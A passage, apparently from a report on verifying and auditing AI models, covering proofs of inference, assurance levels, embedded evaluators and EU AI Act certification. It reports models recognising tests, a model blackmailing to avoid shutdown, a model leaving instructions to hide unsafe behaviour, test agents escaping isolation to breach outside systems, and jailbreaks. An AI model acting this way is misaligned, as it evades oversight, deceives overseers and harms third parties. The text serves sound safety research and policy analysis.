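The company first translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations. It then runs the test as usual and records the answers. Afterwards, it produces a proof for each answer showing that it satisfies the equations. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

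The way the company combines the proofs determines what else stays hidden. If it publishes them as a simple bundle, people can see every answer. A competitor could use the answers to train a copy, but outsiders could also find problems that the total score doesn't show, such as face recognition that works much worse for some groups. With an additional proof, the company can hide the individual answers and reveal only the score. In either case, the proof reveals the general type of model.

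South and colleagues could do this only for tiny models. The largest language model they tested had 250,000 parameters, and a proof for one token took 46 minutes. Proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days, unless several computers worked on it at once. Other systems have since handled much larger models, including one more than a million times larger.

| System | Model tested | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
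|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | 3 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes for one run of the model | 2 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

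The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster check that covers only one path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds but reveals some of the weights to the customer.

The AI company Anthropic and several partners published FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement over an earlier system, VerInf, which Anthropic says took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

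*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and an outsider could work out a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

### Proofs about a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both replace the usual model with a version that calculates only with whole numbers, because a mathematical proof requires a calculation that always gives exactly the same result. Language models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or with how many requests the computer processes together.

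The whole-number version can give different answers from the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86% of cases. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A failed proof would therefore not show that a company had swapped its model. The mismatch matters less if the company tests the whole-number version and also uses it for customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid the mismatch by proving replies from models that run in the usual way.

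FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. By default, each proof checks a single token, although users can choose a looser check of the whole reply. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve doesn't check random word choices and would accept a reply that somebody had cut short. Sable checks both the random word choices and whether the reply is complete.

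Anthropic's researchers used a program called Lean to check the mathematical proof that FlashProve is secure. But they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the software people run all describe the same system. This is close to Thompson's problem, since a correct text doesn't guarantee a correct program. To reduce the risk, they also provide a slower proof checker written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test.

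### What each method leaves to trust

Every method replaces trust in the supplier with trust in something else.

| Method | What it can show | Parts that people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The source code matches the binary | The second compiler and the people who read the source code |
| Audit in an enclave | A model with this hash got this score | The chip maker, its signing keys, the program in the enclave and the test's content |
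| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with this hash gave these answers | The cryptographic assumptions, the program that checks the proof and the test's content |

Having to trust the chip maker is a serious weakness, because researchers have broken enclave hardware several times by observing its behaviour from outside or interfering with its memory. An attacker who can do this may be able to steal the model or sign a false test result. The signed statement includes the version of the basic software, so users can reject results from versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws that nobody has reported yet. In the prototype, Amazon both made the enclaves and ran the computers, so the parties had to trust the company that hosted the audit.

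The auditor could run the test in enclaves from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake the result, but only one to steal the model or the questions.

South and colleagues' proofs depend on random numbers that many people generate together. If all of them kept their secret contributions and cooperated, they could forge proofs, so at least one of them has to be honest. That assumption is usually easier to accept than trust in a single chip maker. But for a company with a secret model, enclaves will probably remain much cheaper than proofs for some time.

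These methods don't improve a poor test. South and colleagues warn that a company could train its model for the chosen questions and then honestly prove its score. A backdoor would also go unnoticed, because the tested and deployed models would both contain it and their hashes would match.

Showing that the live service uses the approved model takes separate evidence. A company can provide a signed statement or a proof with every answer, but generating that many proofs takes a lot of computation. South and colleagues suggest answering immediately and proving only the answers that customers later challenge. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company would fail that challenge only if the approved model could not have given the same answer, and for yes-or-no questions it often could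 have.

The hash also has to cover more than the weights, because a company can change how the product behaves without changing them, by rewriting its hidden instructions, removing a filter or connecting it to new tools. A certifier should therefore include the weights, instructions, filters and tools in the signed statement and require a new statement whenever the company changes any of them.

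## Independent evaluation of frontier models in 2026

A company can prove that its customers get the model that passed a test, but the test may still have missed important dangers. A handful of outside organisations look for those dangers in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. METR, a nonprofit, assesses what models can do and how they might cause harm. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. In the summer of 2026, several models got out of their test environments. The two companies responsible, OpenAI and Anthropic, then promised to let evaluators work inside the company.

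### What evaluators test, and for how long

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the Institute took its present name in February 2025, lists four areas of testing: misuse for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, effects on people and society, a system's ability to act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards.

| Method | What happens | Main limitation |
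|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The model answers questions, and another model grades the answers by experts' criteria | The questions don't mirror real use |
| Agent tests | The model gets tools and completes a task in many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system | Narrow tasks may not predict success at open-ended ones |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists look for dangerous abilities or try to get past the safeguards | Experts cover few areas and usually try each scenario once |
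| Human studies | People attempt a task with the model's help or with existing tools such as internet search | The studies are too slow to cover every danger |

The Institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days. If these give a worrying or surprising result, testers spend one or two weeks on closer testing, or several weeks in serious cases. This saves effort, but if a quick test misses a problem, testers don't run the longer test that might have found it. The Institute calls it an open question how far quick results can replace thorough ones.

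Test results also give only a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because users can get more out of it with better prompts, further training or extra tools. The Institute admits that it is far from measuring what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. As with attacks on image classifiers, failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The Institute therefore judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. Its later results are more exact, but they still apply to particular versions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked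 every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The Institute couldn't properly test that final configuration. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the configuration is safe. This is fair, although the Institute's test evidently helped OpenAI find a weakness before release.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results meaningful outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that testing a whole system instead of a model, or several interacting agents instead of one system, introduces many more sources of variation.

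### What developers use outside assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three services that outsiders can provide:

- *Confirmation:* They repeat the developer's tests or review its methods and reasoning. If a model falls just below a danger threshold, they might repeat exactly those tests. They might also ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology.
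- *Robustness:* They test the developer's safety claims with methods of their own, including attempts to get past the safeguards.
- *Supplementation:* They provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test in a specialised field.

Supplementation improves the developer's own assessment but doesn't independently check it. A company that advertises a "third-party assessment" should therefore specify which service it bought. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term for evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, a definition that covers all three services.

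The Forum leaves most decisions to the developer, including when to involve assessors and how deeply. It also says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it. This is sensible for improving a product, since the developer's own staff know it best, but less satisfactory for a sceptical outsider, because the developer can leave out the areas it is most worried about. The Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

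### Four levels of trust in the company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the position of a sceptical outsider. They want auditors to examine the whole company, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors must take on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors take for granted | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
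| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; questions to several versions of a model, with and without filters, and a limited set of documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least; partial access to the inside of models, samples of training records, and interviews with staff | The company isn't actively deceiving them, and the samples are representative | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
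| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Nobody has a method of cheating that the designers of the checks didn't foresee | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

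The level describes how confident the auditors are, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the safeguards are very poor. As with Common Criteria grades, a buyer who sees only the number learns little. But each AAL comes with a list of what the auditors could have missed, which makes it more helpful in this respect. At AAL-2, for instance, they would not detect a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

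The assumption about samples matters even when the company is honest. Suppose a company runs 40 internal systems, two of them without proper safeguards, and the auditors examine ten chosen at random. They will miss both faulty systems 56% of the time. If the company chooses the ten, the auditors can't calculate this probability.

Brundage and colleagues call mistakes of this kind *abstraction errors*, meaning that the auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. They describe four:

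- The auditors examine the public product while staff use a riskier model internally.
- The company changes a filter, instruction or tool after the test, so the result no longer applies.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the assembled system is not.
- The company protects its public service well and its model weights badly, so a thief can run the model without any safeguards.

The Institute ran into the second problem when it tested GPT-5.5. An AAL-2 audit would have to verify that the audited systems are the ones the company deploys, and attested audits could help with this.

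Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. These sums are small for frontier AI companies. The bigger obstacles are that full access puts trade secrets at risk and that much of the technology for AAL-4 doesn't exist yet. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

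Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which could carry out such audits. These contributors therefore have an interest in the demand for audits, though this doesn't affect the logic of the levels. The paper also proposes strict rules for auditors. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

### Evaluation awareness

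*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This is rarely a concern in ordinary product testing, because a product such as a lock can't recognise a test. A language model reads the test and may notice that the task is artificial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

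A simple calculation shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves with probability *p* when it takes the situation for real. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the testers see misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − *a*) × *p*.

For the X-ray software, 299 random cases without a miss supported an upper limit of 1%. For the language model, 299 clean tests support the same limit only on the failure rate in testing. If the model recognises half of the tests, the rate in real use could be as high as 2%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 10%, and at 99% the tests no longer rule out any rate. More tests would lower these limits, but only if the testers knew what share of the tests the model recognises. They can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning before it answers, but a model could recognise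 a test without writing that down.

An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and repeatedly closed off other options. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail, but not how often this would happen in a real office.

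The AI Security Institute criticised many such studies in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. A useful control would give a model the same task in versions that vary in how much they look like a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the result from the more test-like version shouldn't be used to predict how it behaves in real use.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, and auditors at AAL-2 would use access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. Evaluators can also study what a model did outside tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an example OpenAI had published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A test of the finished model could easily have missed this. Records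 of training and internal use are therefore some of the best evidence available, but outsiders can see them only if the company gives them access.

### Tests that reached the outside world

To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these tests deliberately lower the model's safeguards to measure what it can do. The testers then rely on a trusted part, the isolation that keeps the test environment from affecting real systems. This isolation failed in several tests in the summer of 2026.

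In July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them apart from one another, according to a summary by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

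The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop them. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents in its own test had probably been responsible. It made this public the next day. A test environment therefore needs monitoring that works even if the isolation fails.

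The large number of agents made them harder to isolate. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap in the isolation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If they can share what they find, hundreds may be able to use a gap that one of them discovers. An environment that has safely contained single agents for months may therefore be unsafe for a large group.

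Other test environments failed too. On 4 August OpenAI announced that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI blamed the test configurations and controls in combination with the models' growing capabilities. The partners found these incidents in their own tests, so independent laboratories can create risks as well as detect them. A certifier should examine a laboratory's isolation before the test as well as its results afterwards.

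The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where Claude models reached the open internet from environments that should have been sealed off and then got into outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest misconfigured test to April. Outsiders therefore learned of that test at least three months after it took place, and two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its own breach.

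In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses gave the companies time to make repairs, but while the external tests are suspended, outsiders learn less about what new models can do.

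### What the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. If all three had spent six eight-hour days only reading the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each one.

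The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These disclosures help readers decide how much weight to give each finding. The investigators could check a specific claim by reading the messages it was based on, but it was much harder to check whether the agents had missed something important, because nobody had read everything.

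The investigation also shows why time on site isn't a good measure of an audit. Six days is less than the AAL-1 audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, but the investigators saw internal records that a tester with months of ordinary access would never have seen. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's report of August 2026, also assessed the agents' motives, which OpenAI could not have learned from test scores. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than simply to steal the answers.

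### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House accord on independent assessment later that month.

Anthropic has gone further so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues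 who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers told only that an "independent evaluator" examined Claude can't know which arrangement applied.

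OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length and calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the partners' access is nothing like an employee's.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of an employee | Own reports without approval; Anthropic can redact listed kinds of information |
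| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and approved staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents, for six weeks from early December | Results about released models only, with redactions |

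METR will also search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inside of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so in the Frontier Model Forum's terms this is mostly supplementation. Transluce's review is confirmation, and Apollo and METR mainly test for robustness.

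None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This matters because a company can have good tests and still ignore the results. An AAL-2 audit would include such a check, and METR's work at Anthropic covers safety practices.

### Disputes over access

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

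In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

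She is right that this is a serious restriction. The Uber crash in Tempe involved decisions such as removing the second operator, which an auditor is more likely to learn about from staff than from a model's answers. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October made the dispute worse. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right,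 but even justified dismissals may make other employees more hesitant to speak to an assessor.

By December, Apollo had said that OpenAI narrowed the assessment in one of the pilots (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would not support a claim that the models are safe, but it would still be useful if Apollo can explain what it was unable to check, and its agreement with OpenAI allows this.

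### Freedom to publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve whole reports.

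The same information can be commercially valuable and important for judging a risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first results from Anthropic, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

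METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, so they have to trust METR. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Trusting METR is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has less to gain from a favourable result.

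A second team with access to the same evidence could reduce that dependence. So could a body that reads the unredacted report, as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will do with Transluce's report. The committee is formally independent of OpenAI's management, but outsiders would find a government body more convincing because the committee's members sit on the foundation's board.

OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Auditors have good reason to worry about those models, since employees may use them with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has also agreed not to request redactions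 merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### Who pays

Anthropic's criteria for independence say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, fits that description poorly. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, which is led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

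Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could damage a partnership that may be worth much more than the audit. Faculty's reports may still be accurate, but readers have less reason to rely on them than on METR's.

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, devices and office space. Refusing money protects Transluce from one kind of pressure, but somebody else has to pay the staff, and a small nonprofit can't afford many such projects. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company, even if it worked for free.

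Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish the terms of each audit and that staff wait before moving between auditor and developer. These rules would make conflicts of interest visible, but companies would still choose their own auditors. A common fund could solve that problem if all developers paid into it and an independent body assigned the auditors.

### A safety case for a training run

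The incidents of 2026 happened before release, while companies were still training and testing their models. A safety case for a finished product would have come too late. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments complement its safety cases, and Apollo's task shows what such a case could look like for a training run. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
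2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the developers could detect it.

Together these could support the top claim that the model isn't covertly working against its developers. They don't guarantee it, because a model could recognise the tests and wait for a better opportunity. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts means little if the monitoring would have missed them. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

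Timing is a further difficulty, because Apollo's evidence comes from models that already exist, at least as unfinished versions. Before a new training run starts, a developer can only argue from earlier models and its planned precautions. If the new model may be much more capable than the last, the last model's good behaviour is weak evidence. The case would then have to rest mainly on safeguards outside the model, such as isolation, monitoring and a rule for when to stop.

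Engineers can test these guards in advance by asking an independent team to attack the environment, insert harmless signs of an escape to see whether the monitoring detects them, and measure how long it takes to stop every agent. If the monitoring detects all 59 signs in a random sample of the kinds of escape that the team considers plausible, the formula for the X-ray software gives 95% confidence that the monitoring misses at most about 5% of such escapes. This doesn't cover escapes that nobody on the team thought of, which a more capable model is more likely to find.

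## What certification laws and accords require

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and decided what to show them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require some outside checks. Some of their laws require assessors to judge a system, while others only require them to check whether the developer followed its own safety plan.

### Accuracy and robustness under the EU AI Act

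The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I. In both cases the assessment covers the whole system for a stated purpose, including its instructions and the arrangements for human oversight.

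Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. In the instructions, the maker must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through a backup or a fail-safe plan. It must also resist attacks such as manipulated training data and adversarial examples.

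These duties cover most of the weaknesses that testers looked for in robots and image classifiers. But Article 15 sets no numerical limits, which fits Nessler and colleagues' criticism that the Act lacks testable requirements. The company selling the X-ray software must decide for itself whether missing 1% of pneumonia cases is "appropriate", and then defend that figure.

Aircraft and cars are mostly outside these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 law amending the Act, lists the few articles that apply to aircraft and cars, and Article 15 is not one of them. Aviation authorities such as EASA have to write their own requirements.

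### When the maker may assess itself

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The maker |
| Biometric systems, if the maker has fully applied the official standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
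| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The body that already assesses the product |

A maker that assesses itself under Annex VI checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. No outsider has to see this evidence before the product goes on sale, although authorities can demand it later. The CE mark on software that screens job applicants therefore shows only that the maker has declared that the software complies.

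This saves time and money for makers of thousands of fairly simple products. But a rejected applicant can't easily tell that the software made a mistake, so errors may go unreported for years. Outside assessment would be particularly useful in such cases.

### X-ray software on its way to a certificate

The X-ray software needs a notified body because European law already requires one for diagnostic software whose errors could seriously harm patients. The procedure combines that law with parts of Annex VII of the AI Act:

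1. The company states the intended purpose, for instance detecting pneumonia in adults in emergency departments, and the accuracy it claims.
2. It analyses the risks, tests the software and describes both in the technical documentation. It also plans how it will monitor the software after sale.
3. The notified body audits the company's quality management and examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data.
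4. If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body can demand more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out suitable ones itself.
5. It can examine the trained model, including its weights, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
6. If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, and the company can add the CE mark and sell the product throughout the EU. If the training data are the problem, the company must retrain the model before it applies again.
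7. The notified body returns for periodic audits and may test the software again.

This procedure requires a notified body to judge the system itself, but mostly on the company's evidence, so the body's power to demand more tests is essential. The Act doesn't oblige it to use that power. One body might require a test on 299 new, randomly chosen pneumonia cases, while another might accept a benchmark that the company has used for years.

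The company can't lawfully sell the software without completing the procedure. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

Notified bodies would reach more consistent decisions if they used the same technical standards. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

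In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, the standard gained this legal status on 14 October. It covers quality management, so a company's compliance with it is evidence that the company is well organised, but not that its X-ray software is accurate.

The other standards are taking longer. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May. iTeh Standards lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for one on keeping logs (*prEN 18229-1*). The responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

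To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The committee will address comments from the consultation in the next version, so companies may rely on the first edition before experts correct its faults.

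Legislators have postponed the requirements too. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts the delay at 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in products, to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until August 2028 the notified body can assess the X-ray software only under medical-device law.

Some of the requirements may also change before then. The Commission can limit duties in the AI Act where a product law has matching ones that protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so the X-ray company can't yet be sure which duties it will have.

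### When an update needs a new assessment

A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

If the company wants to offer its X-ray software for children, the software's purpose changes and it needs a new assessment. Changing only the colour of a button probably doesn't require one. Retraining the model is harder to classify. Suppose retraining lowers the overall miss rate from 0.8% to 0.6% but raises it from 1% to 4% on images from portable machines. The company might call this an improvement, but a hospital that uses mostly portable machines would want a new assessment.

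The company can avoid the dispute by planning for retraining from the start. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the maker defined in advance and included in the original assessment. The plan could require each new version to pass a test on fresh cases, with separate limits for portable machines. It could also include the error control that Schweighofer and colleagues propose for repeated tests. The notified body then approves the update method instead of examining each update. This is practical only if the test in the plan is good enough to catch a bad version.

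A customer can also become responsible for the assessment. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the hospital counts as the system's provider. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's maker must give the hospital documentation, information on known failures and access for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have to show that the system is safe without help from the company that knows the model best.

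### The American laws compared

The American laws, the White House accord and Singapore's programme answer the same questions very differently.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Requirements | Who assesses | Evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The Act's own requirements | The maker or a notified body | Documentation, quality management and tests | The maker needs the assessment to sell the system |
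| California SB 813 | An AI system, a model or the controls around it | Standards that the state will identify | A designated organisation | Methods that the organisation proposes | Voluntary; courts can consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The law in question | A registered auditor | Whatever access the company gives, with gaps reported | Auditors must register from 2029 |
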